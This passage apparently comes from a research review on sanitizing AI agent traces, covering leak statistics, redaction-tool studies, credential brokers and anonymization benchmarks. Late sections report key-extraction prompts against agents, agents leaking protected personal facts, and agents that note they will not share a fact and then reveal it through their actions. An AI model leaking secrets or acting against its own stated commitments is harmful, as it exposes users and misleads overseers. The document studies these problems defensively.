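Suppose 20% of the entries in the agents' debugging logs contain a secret. A log entry marked "clean" then has a 2.9% chance of containing one, which is higher than the 2% chance for an ordinary message that nobody has scanned. A person who sees the same "clean" result on a log entry and an ordinary message can't tell from it that the log entry is more likely to contain a secret.

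### How much extra sharing cancels the benefit

If people respond to a sanitizer by sharing *k* times as much sensitive material, the number of leaks changes by a factor of *k*(1 − *r*). Total leaks go up once *k* is greater than:

1 / (1 − *r*)

A sanitizer with 88% recall would do net harm only if people shared more than eight times as much as they would without it, while at 50% recall the threshold falls to twice as much.

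The same reasoning works for re-identification. The break-even point is the leak rate without the sanitizer divided by the leak rate with it. The table applies this to results from *RAT-Bench*, averaged over its 12 tools, and to the masked interviews in *AgentDoxx*.

| What leaks | Without a sanitizer | With one | Break-even increase in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets, 98% recall | 100% | 2% | 50 times |
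| Secrets, 88% recall | 100% | 12% | 8.3 times |
| Secrets, 50% recall | 100% | 50% | 2 times |
| Identity, details stated plainly | 100% | 44% | 2.3 times |
| Identity, non-standard wording | 98% | 69% | 1.4 times |
| Identity, interviews with names masked | 75% | 62% | 1.2 times |
| Identity, details only implied | 32% | 28% | 1.1 times |

The lower rows are rough, because the texts were unusually revealing and the gap between 32% and 28% could be partly chance. But they differ greatly from the top rows. A good secret scanner reduces risk so much that ordinary carelessness is unlikely to cancel the benefit. With a name detector, a little carelessness could cancel it when the remaining text fits only one person, as in the Tarnwick message about the surgeon.

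The formula assumes that people would have shared something anyway. If a manager would never have shown the raw logs to a contractor but now sends them because a sanitizer has run, any sensitive data the sanitizer missed is a new leak. Decisions like this probably matter more than small changes in individual habits, since one approval can release a whole archive.

The formula also counts leaks regardless of who receives them. If people share twice as much, with recipients who are four times as likely to misuse what leaks, a scanner with 88% recall reduces expected harm by only 4%.

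However, sharing more can be sensible, because a sanitizer makes each message safer and the contractor may need the logs to do the job. People are overconfident only if they would share less after learning how much the sanitizer misses. An experiment therefore has to measure what people believe as well as what they send.

### People who feel in control disclose more

*Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, reports the best-known experiments on this kind of effect. They compare privacy controls to seat belts, which save fewer lives than engineers would predict because some drivers who wear them take more risks. Economists call this the Peltzman effect. Some research suggests that seat belts have also increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. This part of the analogy fits agents well, because the person who forwards a trace is often not the person it describes.

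In the first experiment, 132 students answered up to 40 questions for a new campus networking site. One group learned that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. Random selection halved the risk of exposure but also took the decision to publish away from the students. The students whose profiles were certain to be published faced the greater risk, yet they answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions, against 61.5% in the other group.

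The gap probably isn't mostly due to people making less effort on a profile that may never appear, because the two groups wrote about the same amount in answer to open-ended questions and the gap was widest for the intrusive questions.

The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could see the site. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty as well as other students could read the profiles. When publication was certain, adding faculty made less difference. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that feeling in control of release distracts people from who will have access. The statistics for the certain group contain an error, since the reported *t* value of 0.864 would give a *p* value of about .39, not the printed .052. Correcting the *p* value would, if anything, help their argument, because the wider audience would then have no detectable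 effect on that group.

The third experiment most resembles a decision about releasing data. The researchers asked 134 students about behavior such as stealing, lying and taking drugs, and planned to publish the answers in a research bulletin. Some students could prevent publication only by skipping a question. Others could allow publication by ticking a box, either one for the whole survey or one per question. Everyone with a single box ticked it, and students with boxes released more answers than those without. One group also had boxes for gender, age and country of birth. Everyone in that group agreed to publish all three, and they released about as many sensitive answers as the group with a single box, although these details made them much easier to identify.

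These results show that a reassuring feature can increase disclosure while the danger stays the same or grows, but not that a sanitizer would have this effect. The students chose what to reveal about themselves, whereas a sanitizer usually doesn't let anyone choose. An engineer who forwards a log may feel less in control because software has edited it.

The size of the effect is still a useful benchmark. The students who felt in control answered 1.3 times as many intrusive questions. If a "clean" label increased sharing by the same factor, a scanner with 88% recall would still reduce leaked secrets by 84%. But for texts that imply personal details, people would share 130 with the sanitizer for every 100 they would have shared without it, and re-identifications would rise from 32 to about 37.

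Brandimarte and colleagues also cite earlier research in which privacy assurances had the opposite effect and made people "clam up", presumably by reminding them that there was something to worry about. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment that traces people's seemingly inconsistent disclosures to uncertainty about risk. If that is right, a label's effect may depend on whether it makes people feel more or less certain about the risk.

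### What people do with redaction tools

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) reports the largest relevant test of a redaction tool. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterward, 66 of them submitted their transcripts unedited, 62 could edit them freely, and 60 could edit them with help from a language model. The model underlined personal details and offered a placeholder or a vaguer phrase for each.

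| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in personal details | None | 2.6% more | 41.2% fewer |
| Personal details per message at the end | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| "More confident about what I shared" (out of 5) | Not asked | 4.00 | 3.97 |

People who edited freely were just as confident as those who had help, although they had removed nothing overall. Many had fixed typos or added to their answers instead. This is good evidence that confidence is a poor guide to protection. It also weakens the case for blaming automation, because the misplaced confidence was in people's own editing, while the group with automated suggestions had some reason to be confident.

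The study also allows a rough check on whether people are less careful when they expect to edit later. Li and colleagues told both editing groups before the interview that they would be able to revise their answers. Back-calculating from the table gives about 0.25 personal details per message before editing for the free-editing group, the same as for the group that could not edit, and about 0.18 for the group with AI suggestions. So neither editing group seems to have disclosed more because they expected to remove it later. But this was a single session with a tool nobody had used before, and any complacency would probably develop over weeks, as people got used to a tool that seemed to work.

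There were small signs that people undid some of the protection. A few accepted a vaguer phrase and then made it more specific, for example by changing "a major city" to "Northern California". The quarter of people who had disclosed the most details also removed the smallest share of them, 36%, compared with 62% for the quarter who had disclosed the fewest.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) examines what people do about details that a privacy tool misses. Ten computer science students did office tasks with a copy of ChatGPT, first without a privacy panel and a few days later with one. The panel held each message before it was sent and listed any names, addresses, Social Security numbers and similar items. The researchers deliberately built it to ignore other sensitive details, such as bank account numbers and health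 information.

Only one student looked for details that the panel had not flagged. Four others noticed some, or said there might be some, and left them in. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators call this automation bias. People with an alarm tend to stop looking for problems that the alarm doesn't report.

Two students also treated one protection as a reason to skip another. One let the company train on the conversation because the panel had already removed "most of the important information". The other turned off training and chat memory, then stopped removing personal details. We would expect this behavior if protections gave people false assurance, but two people out of ten is very weak evidence.

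The same study also contains evidence that the panel made people more careful. Without the panel, eight of the ten participants showed no sign of thinking about privacy, so they had no careful habits for it to undermine. With it, most of them removed something, and four began deleting details by hand before the panel appeared. Practice may explain part of this, since the session with the panel always came second.

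Users can also lose trust quickly. In *Rescriber*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 12 people try two versions of a browser extension that highlights personal details in a ChatGPT message. On average, people removed or blurred 8.0 details with the version that used GPT-4o, but only 4.1 with the version that used a much smaller model. Their ratings of the two versions did not differ statistically significantly. With 12 people, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the median rating for one question ("fewer privacy concerns") fell from 5 to 4. But one user noticed that the tool had missed something he expected it to catch, and said, "It loses all of its reputability with me right away."

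These two results suggest that people judge a redaction tool by the mistakes they can see. The extension's users were checking text they had just written or read. But an engineer who forwards a 200-page agent trace has usually read very little of it and would rarely notice sensitive text the tool missed.

Some people also misjudge what a successful redaction achieves. One student in the study by Nezhad and colleagues copied an insurance document without the name at the top and said that "as long as we just exclude the name, it should be fine". Several people who tried the extension thought that hiding one or two details was enough. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a compromise between privacy and usefulness. It may often be a reasonable one, but it fails when the remaining details fit only one person. Better detection of names would not correct the belief that hiding a few details is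 enough.

### Why organizations trust the label

An organization has fewer chances than an individual to find out that its trust in a sanitizer is misplaced. People complain about false alarms but rarely notice misses, so a team may go for years without a known incident and conclude that its sanitizer works.

Published scores tend to add to this confidence. Most tests use a fixed list of identifiers, and *RAT-Bench* points out that developers can tune their tools to that list. The tools may then do well on the benchmark but badly on details outside the list.

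Researchers and vendors often don't explain the limits of their privacy tools. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting the text that people send to language models. More than half did not discuss how the method might fail. They also reviewed 11 publicly available tools, all of which were meant for general chatbot use rather than a particular setting such as medicine. They argue that such tools create "a false sense of security" and may lead people to share more. Their review is good evidence that users get little information about limits, but it didn't measure what users do.

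Companies also have a legal reason to call their sanitized traces anonymous. Most privacy laws do not apply to anonymous data, even when a company sends it abroad. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does apply to pseudonymous data, where someone has removed the direct identifiers but a person can still be identified with additional information. A company that can call its traces anonymous therefore avoids many duties it would have if it admitted they were pseudonymous.

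Under the GDPR, data is anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, directly or indirectly, whatever the company calls it. The Tarnwick message would almost certainly fail this test, because the hospital has only one children's heart surgeon. The UK's data protection regulator now also expects companies to consider whether someone could use a language model to identify people. The law gives companies a reason to claim anonymity accurately, but a company benefits from the label immediately and faces consequences for a mistake only if somebody discovers it.

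The people who make these decisions also tend to be handling someone else's information. One student in the chatbot study admitted being more careful with their own contact details than with other people's, "which is not good". Another took the opposite view and shared their own details freely because they were "just my details". Nobody has measured which attitude is more common among people who handle agent traces.

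### Whether warnings are enough

Some developers do state the limits clearly. OpenAI writes in its model card for Privacy Filter that the filter does not guarantee anonymity, legal compliance or safety. It lists "treating unredacted output as safe for release" as a misuse, along with relying on the default settings without testing them on the user's own data. It also lists what the filter is likely to miss, including unusual personal names, initials, new credential formats and secrets split up by surrounding code. It recommends keeping human review for medical, legal, financial and similar work.

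This is sound advice, and it reaches the developer who installs the filter, but the manager who later sees "[NAME]" in a message will probably never read a model card.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) warned its participants that sanitization could miss sensitive data. Sixteen people uploaded their recorded coding sessions to a system that replays them with different AI agents. Before the upload, software on each person's computer replaced passwords, keys, email addresses and usernames with placeholders. The consent form said that this step "only finds text that matches fixed patterns" and that a chat could still contain a password, a name or code the person had no right to share. It advised people to read the whole chat before selecting it.

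Of the studies here, this one comes closest to the situation that matters, because people were deciding whether to release real agent traces after a sanitizer had run. But Kim and colleagues were testing their replay system and did not measure the effect of the warning. They had no group that saw the same form without it. The warning was also inconsistent with the next page, where people chose which chats to upload and the site stated without qualification that it deletes sensitive details, including keys and passwords. Someone who had skimmed the consent form would have made the decision with the more reassuring version in mind.

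The chatbot study is weak evidence that small warnings do little. The privacy panel had a note at the bottom that its list might not include everything sensitive, but only one student in ten looked for anything it had missed. The others may not have read the note, or may have decided that made-up details in a research task weren't worth the effort.

A more specific warning might work better. "This scan may have missed something" is true of every scan, so people soon learn to ignore it. With a message such as "We checked for passwords and keys, but not for information that identifies a patient," readers would know what to look for. A company could also occasionally insert a harmless dummy secret and show staff when the scanner misses it, since one user trusted the browser extension less after seeing it miss something. No study covered here has tested either idea.

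### The case for sanitizers, and how to test it

For credentials, the evidence favors using a sanitizer. If people behave as they did before, a sanitizer that removes most secrets prevents most leaks, and nothing in the experiments suggests that staff would share eight times as many secrets because a scanner was running. In many companies, the realistic alternative is sending the same messages unscanned, rather than having someone review them carefully. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge a similar argument, that an imperfect tool is better than none, but reply that it can be worse if it makes people complacent, which is possible but has not been shown.

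Sanitization is much less clearly beneficial for text that describes people. The sanitizer removes less of the risk from such text, many people overestimate what hiding a name achieves, and a modest increase in sharing would cancel the benefit. It is not known whether sharing does increase.

A company or a research group could find out fairly cheaply. Researchers could show employees a series of messages written by agents and ask whether they would forward each one to a colleague, an outside contractor or a public forum. They would divide the employees at random into groups:

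- The original message, with no label.
- The sanitized message, with no label.
- The sanitized message, labeled as clean.
- The sanitized message, labeled as clean, with a specific warning.
- The original message, falsely labeled as clean.

The researchers would invent all the secrets and people in the messages, so the false label would harm nobody. Comparing the two groups that see the original message would separate the effect of the label from that of the editing. The researchers would also record whether people opened the full text before forwarding it, and ask them to estimate how many of 100 such messages still contained something sensitive. The label would have created false assurance if people guessed one in a thousand when the truth was one in fifty, and forwarded more messages as a result.

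The study would need to be larger than the ones on redaction tools. Suppose 40% of people would forward a message with no label and 52% would forward the same message with one, the same ratio (1.3) as in the student survey. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 270 people per group if each person judged one message, or fewer if each judged many.

A survey would still miss slow changes in habits and one-off decisions to release an archive. A large company could detect these by introducing its sanitizer in some departments several months before others, then comparing how much agent text each department sends outside, who receives it, and how many dummy secrets it contains. If the departments with the sanitizer sent 10% more text, the company could stop worrying about its credentials but not about its patients' privacy. If they sent ten times as much, more secrets would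 leak than without the sanitizer, even if its scanner had 88% recall.

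## Tests of stronger protections

An ordinary sanitizer looks for sensitive details after an agent has written them. Some alternatives keep the details from the agent, while others rewrite much more of the text or restrict who receives it. Researchers have tested most of these alternatives on invented data, and the results are far more encouraging for passwords and keys than for descriptions of people.

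### Credentials an agent can use but not read

An agent can call an outside service without seeing the valid key that the request needs. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the key, adds it to the agent's request and sends the request on. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for agents in an isolated environment, where the agent sees only the dummy value "proxy-managed". With a broker, the Tarnwick agent could have redeployed the export without ever having the new key, so it could not have posted the key to the contractor, and no scanner would have had to recognize the key in the message or the trace.

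Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) tested CapSeal, a broker that also checks each request's destination and format before adding the key. They used prompts designed to make the agent reveal a web API key. Two comparison systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. All three systems completed every legitimate request, and CapSeal added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to a remote command.

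The design almost guarantees this result, because an agent can't reveal a key it never received. The test provides much less evidence about whether the broker's extra checks prevent misuse, because none of the three systems made an unauthorized request, even without a broker.

Misuse is the main risk that remains when an agent uses a broker. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, ran 16 checks on their own company's credential vault, which passed them all. Code running in the agent's environment found no key in its settings or files, and the vault sent none to unrelated sites. One connection failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this exposed nothing. They rated the threat from keys with too many permissions at 20 out of 25 without the vault and 15 with it. These ratings are judgments rather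 than measurements, but the reasoning is sound. An agent that can delete a database through a broker can still delete it by mistake or because of instructions on a malicious web page.

Isolation can also be incomplete. Docker has a setting that passes real login tokens into the agent's environment. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends a broker for other companies' credentials, but warns that code written by the agent can read the key that connects its environment to OpenAI, though that key can't authorize anything else. In the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user describes a program that calls several AI services while it runs, so it couldn't use keys that were available only during setup. *SecureClaw* (2026) analyzes a design that gives the agent a random code in place of each secret. The agent can still learn the type of secret, how long the code remains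 valid and whether a policy allowed its use.

Many agent tools still rely on fixed credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that provide tools to agents. It found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access and withdraw it later. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found keys scattered across startup scripts and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The team moved the keys into a broker beside each agent. A broker might have kept credentials out of the traces stolen from Cursor, but not out of customers' emails to its support team.

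### Keys that expire and records masked at capture

Short-lived keys limit the damage from a secret that has already leaked. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports that working credentials on public websites stayed exposed for 12 months on average, and that their number fell by only 10% in the first month. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who steals a year-old trace, even if a scanner missed the key. Short expiry gives little protection, however, against a thief who tries the key within seconds.

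The expiry date also has to limit how long someone can use a leaked credential. The sample request in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* gives an access token an expiry date of December 31, 2099, presumably as a dummy value. The request also stores a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens. If an agent leaked the refresh token, the access token's short life would make little difference. None of the tests here measured how much harm short-lived keys prevent in practice.

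A company can also mask secrets at capture, removing them from a tool's output before the text enters the agent's context or trace. This still requires a detector, which will miss unfamiliar formats. But the detector has to find only the original secret rather than every copy that a later scan would need to find.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Information exposure accounted for 80.5% of the vulnerable skills, because agent software captures whatever a program prints and feeds it to the model. The paper recommends removing recognizable credentials from the printed output before the model receives it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes how credentials can leak after an agent has read them. In 12 of its benchmark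 tasks, an agent reads credentials for a legitimate reason, such as fixing a database connection. Later in the conversation, the user asks for a document that includes "the database host and API endpoint", and the agent copies the live credentials into it.

Software also has more context when it captures output. A program that has just opened a password file could mask the contents based on their source, including a password alone on a line that a later scan might miss.

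### Why placeholders break an agent's work

If a sanitizer masks text before the model reads it, the model may no longer be able to do its task. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) replaced names, places, dates and other details with generic labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for judging the tone of film reviews barely changed, from 95.8% to 95.5%, but its score on school math problems fell from 96.9% to 44.6%. On puzzles about seven people swapping objects, it fell from 100% to 4.8%, probably because everyone now had the same label. Masking only names, places and organizations brought the math score back to 90.1%. Today's much stronger models still can't calculate with a number that is missing.

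Sanitization can also disrupt an agent's work, because agents put what they read into commands. If a sanitizer replaces a file path with "PATH", the agent can't open the file. If it replaces a key with "API_KEY", the agent may treat the key as unset.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes software that runs on the user's side and rewrites text before it goes to the model provider. It replaces private details in file paths with labels but keeps the structure, so `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The rewritten path still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder. SlotGuard replaces each secret with a random fake in the same format. A local table records what each substitute stands for. When the model outputs a command that uses a substitute, SlotGuard checks the command and restores the real value just before it runs.

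Xia and Park compared four versions of the same 200 tasks. The typed placeholders came from rules for an existing tool and named the type of detail they replaced, such as an email address or API key. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Original text | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
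| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Xia and Park also planted 852 credentials in 200 invented sessions. Typed placeholders leaked 23.5% of them, and SlotGuard leaked none. The placeholders failed on all 200 secrets that were split into pieces, which accounts for the full 23.5%. SlotGuard avoided these leaks by tracking related fragments during a session. The 23.5% depends on how many split secrets the researchers chose to plant, so it doesn't show how often placeholders would leak in ordinary work.

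The basic rewriting takes about 14 microseconds per turn. An optional language model that looks for sensitive filenames takes about three-quarters of a second. On 30 test filenames, the model raised recall from 40% to 100%.

SlotGuard mainly protects users from the model provider and anyone who breaks into the provider's systems. It would have helped against the attackers who read incoming prompts at the three companies that Dragos exposed. But if the Tarnwick agent used a local tool to post a message, SlotGuard would probably restore the surgeon's name first, because it is designed to let local actions work normally. It also leaves descriptions such as "only children's heart surgeon" in place. Xia and Park did not test it on real company traces or against an attacker trying to reconstruct the hidden values.

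### Protecting know-how in a trace

A trace with no names or keys can still show how a company does its work. It may contain a formula for ranking drug candidates, the threshold for rejecting one, or the steps an expert takes when a calculation fails. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026), which is unrelated to the multilingual benchmark of the same name, describes a way to hide such details.

Their method, RedAct, needs the company's private instructions for the task. One language model uses them to list the formulas, thresholds and other items to protect, and a person merges duplicates. Another model then rewrites the trace, describing those items in general terms but keeping the final answer, tool names and order of events.

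They tested it on 75 long tasks. Without the private instructions, six AI models passed an average of 68.0% of the checks on their work. With the instructions, they passed 76.5%. When the models instead learned from original traces, the best of three methods brought them to 73.7%. Normalized skill transfer expresses this gain as a share of the full benefit:

(73.7 − 68.0) / (76.5 − 68.0) = 67.1%

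Before RedAct rewrote the traces, the three methods scored between 44.7% and 67.1%. Afterward, all three scored below zero, with the highest at −5.9%, so on average the models would have done slightly better without the traces. The rewritten traces kept 91.0% to 96.6% of the evidence an auditor would need, such as final answers and tool names. They also still contained about 29% of the protected items.

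RedAct was less effective than the averages suggest on the 17 hardest tasks, where the original instructions helped most, raising the average from 51.3% to 63.5%. Models that turned the original traces into written instructions reached 57.8%, and those that used the rewritten traces reached 56.1%. RedAct therefore reduced the share of the gain that this method recovered only from about 53% to 39%, although it removed the whole gain for the other two methods. More traces also helped the copier. With eight rewritten traces as examples, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52.5% of all tasks, compared with 49.8% when it had none.

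Asking a model to rewrite a trace in general terms does not give a company the same protection. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, generic rewriting still let 51.6% of the skill through for one method, compared with −36.6% for rewriting from the list. RedAct protects only what the owner has written down, and it is not designed to hide people's identities.

### Attacking the text and rewriting it

In iterative anonymization, one language model tries to infer personal details from a text, and a model then rewrites the passages that revealed them. The two steps repeat until the inference fails or the process reaches a set number of rounds. This could catch clues that no pattern covers, such as the surgeon's absences.

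*RAT-Bench* tests four versions that differ only in the list of details to hide. The table shows the percentage of people its attacker could still re-identify, with a single pass of GPT-4.1 for comparison.

| What the anonymizer looked for | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 types of detail in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| The same 15 plus 10 others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
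| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| The list built into Presidio | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| Single pass with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| No anonymizer | 100% | 98% | 32% |

The method beat every other tool in the main comparison on plain details when it had the right list. With an incomplete list, it did worse than a single pass by the same model and used much more computing power. One likely reason is that an attacker told to look for age and occupation stops once it can't find them, even if the text still contains a passport number.

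The 2% is also optimistic because GPT-4.1 acted as both the anonymizer and the final attacker. A stronger model, or one that can search the web, may succeed where GPT-4.1 failed. Xin and colleagues found weaker protection with a fixed list of eight attributes and three rounds of rewriting. Their attacker still recovered 47% of the information in medical records and 54% in chatbot conversations, compared with 74% in both after Azure's tool. Much of what remained was outside the eight attributes.

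Adding ten irrelevant types of detail to the list did little harm, so the list can be long. Tarnwick General could list absences, treatment schedules and jobs that only one person holds, because it knows what its scheduling agent handles. A company that releases the traces of a general-purpose assistant would find such a list much harder to write. The *AgentDoxx* team had an advantage similar to Tarnwick General's when it replaced true details with false ones.

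### Vaguer text and noisier text

Replacing a detail with a broader term can preserve more of a document than deleting the detail. The method by Pilán and colleagues tests whether a model can guess each original detail from five increasingly vague replacements. For 22% of the details, the model guessed the original from each of the five, so the method used a plain label instead.

People who checked a sample judged 93% of the replacements truthful, compared with about 20% for a tool that invents realistic substitutes. However, 15% of the replacements were truthful but no vaguer than the original. For example, "unemployed" became "jobless", which hides nothing.

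To measure usefulness, Pilán and colleagues grouped court documents by subject, before and after sanitizing them, and scored how well the groups matched. On the smaller test set, deletion scored 30%, labels 64% and their method 80%. But their method was slow. On one graphics card, the model took about three hours to propose replacements for 127 documents, and the guessing tests took 15 to 20 times longer. That is over 20 minutes per document, which is acceptable for an archive but too slow for a message that has to go out immediately.

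The method was only slightly riskier than deletion, but even after deletion, the attacker matched about one document in ten to the right person from about 2,500 candidates. People had marked the details to remove in advance, so any clues they missed stayed in every version. Generalizing is a better way to treat the details people find, but it doesn't solve this problem.

Differential privacy covers details that nobody has marked as sensitive, but it degrades the text far more. Xin and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the coherence of synthetic medical records from 1 to 5. Ordinary synthetic records scored 3.48, while those made with differential privacy scored 2.23 at ε = 1,024 and 2.04 at ε = 3. One record described a man in good health with no abnormalities on examination, then reported tenderness in his back and limbs and a growth in his abdomen.

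The loss was just as clear for chatbot conversations. Xin and colleagues measured how well the synthetic set kept the original mix of topics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a set spread evenly over all topics. Ordinary synthetic conversations scored 0.63, and those at ε = 3 scored −0.46. Newer methods may lose less, but the contractor still can't use a synthetic collection to find out what happened to one particular export.

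### Checks before release

The UK data protection regulator recommends a motivated-intruder test, which checks whether a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge could identify someone from the data using resources such as the internet and public records. *RAT-Bench* notes that an intruder could also use language models.

The test has become cheap to run. Li's searches to identify scientists Anthropic had interviewed cost less than 50 cents each, so searching for all 1,250 participants before publication would have cost at most about $625. Such a search can find clues that no detector has a category for. But the intruder in the test is a stranger, so a pass is weak evidence that a colleague couldn't recognize a participant. The result also applies only to the models and public information available when the test was run.

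Human reviewers can notice things that software misses, as the analyst in Gorijala's test did, but they also overlook things, as the people who approved the Northern Irish police spreadsheet did. None of the studies here measured how well people review long agent traces.

Checking a small sample also provides weak evidence when misses are rare. In the earlier example, about one in 409 "clean" messages still contained a secret. A reviewer who never missed a secret and read 100 randomly chosen messages would find none 78% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 messages contains a secret, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 and find none. A company would do better to send reviewers the riskiest material, such as debugging logs, messages about patients and anything about to be made public.

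Planted test secrets make misses easier to measure, because the company knows where they are. If a sanitizer catches all 300 dummy keys, its miss rate for such keys is probably below 1%. The dummies have to match the ways agents really write secrets. If Xia and Park had planted only whole credentials, the typed placeholders would have shown 0% leakage instead of 23.5%, and a company might have bought the tool because of that result. Dummy keys also can't show whether a sanitizer hides identities. To test that, a company could plant messages about invented employees, each with a job and a schedule, then give a model the sanitized messages and an invented staff list and ask it to name the employees.

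### Fewer recipients

The contractor at Tarnwick needed to know that the export worked again and which version of the code it used. It didn't need the surgeon's leave dates. If the agent had sent those dates in a separate message to the staff who arrange cover, the contractor would have had nothing to infer, and the staff could have had the full details they needed.

Agents can't yet make this choice reliably. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested whether agents pass on protected personal facts during ordinary tasks. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's agent software, succeeded at 96.9% of the tasks but disclosed protected facts in 45.0% of them on the first run. That share rose to 54.1% over repeated runs. The same model disclosed less in a different agent program, so the software around a model affects how much it discloses.

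A company can set firmer limits outside the model. *L3M* (2026) describes a pair of agents, one with access to private files but no network, and the other with network access but no private files. The private agent can send the other only short messages, which is meant to limit how much private material can get out, whatever the messages contain. The messages must also have a fixed length, because a varying length could carry information. L3M doesn't enforce the limit yet. Even if it did, a random 16-character key fits in 12 bytes, so the limit would protect a whole archive much better than a single password.

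Agents can also reveal a secret without writing it down. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that learn a private fact while using a web browser. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the fact, but its later choices revealed it in 784 of them (56.7%). In one case, Claude noted that it was continuing "without sharing this plan info with the new site", then opened that site's guide for customers on the Plus plan. A sanitizer would have found nothing to mask, because the agent revealed the customer's plan by clicking a link. Withholding the customer's plan from the agent would have prevented this leak.
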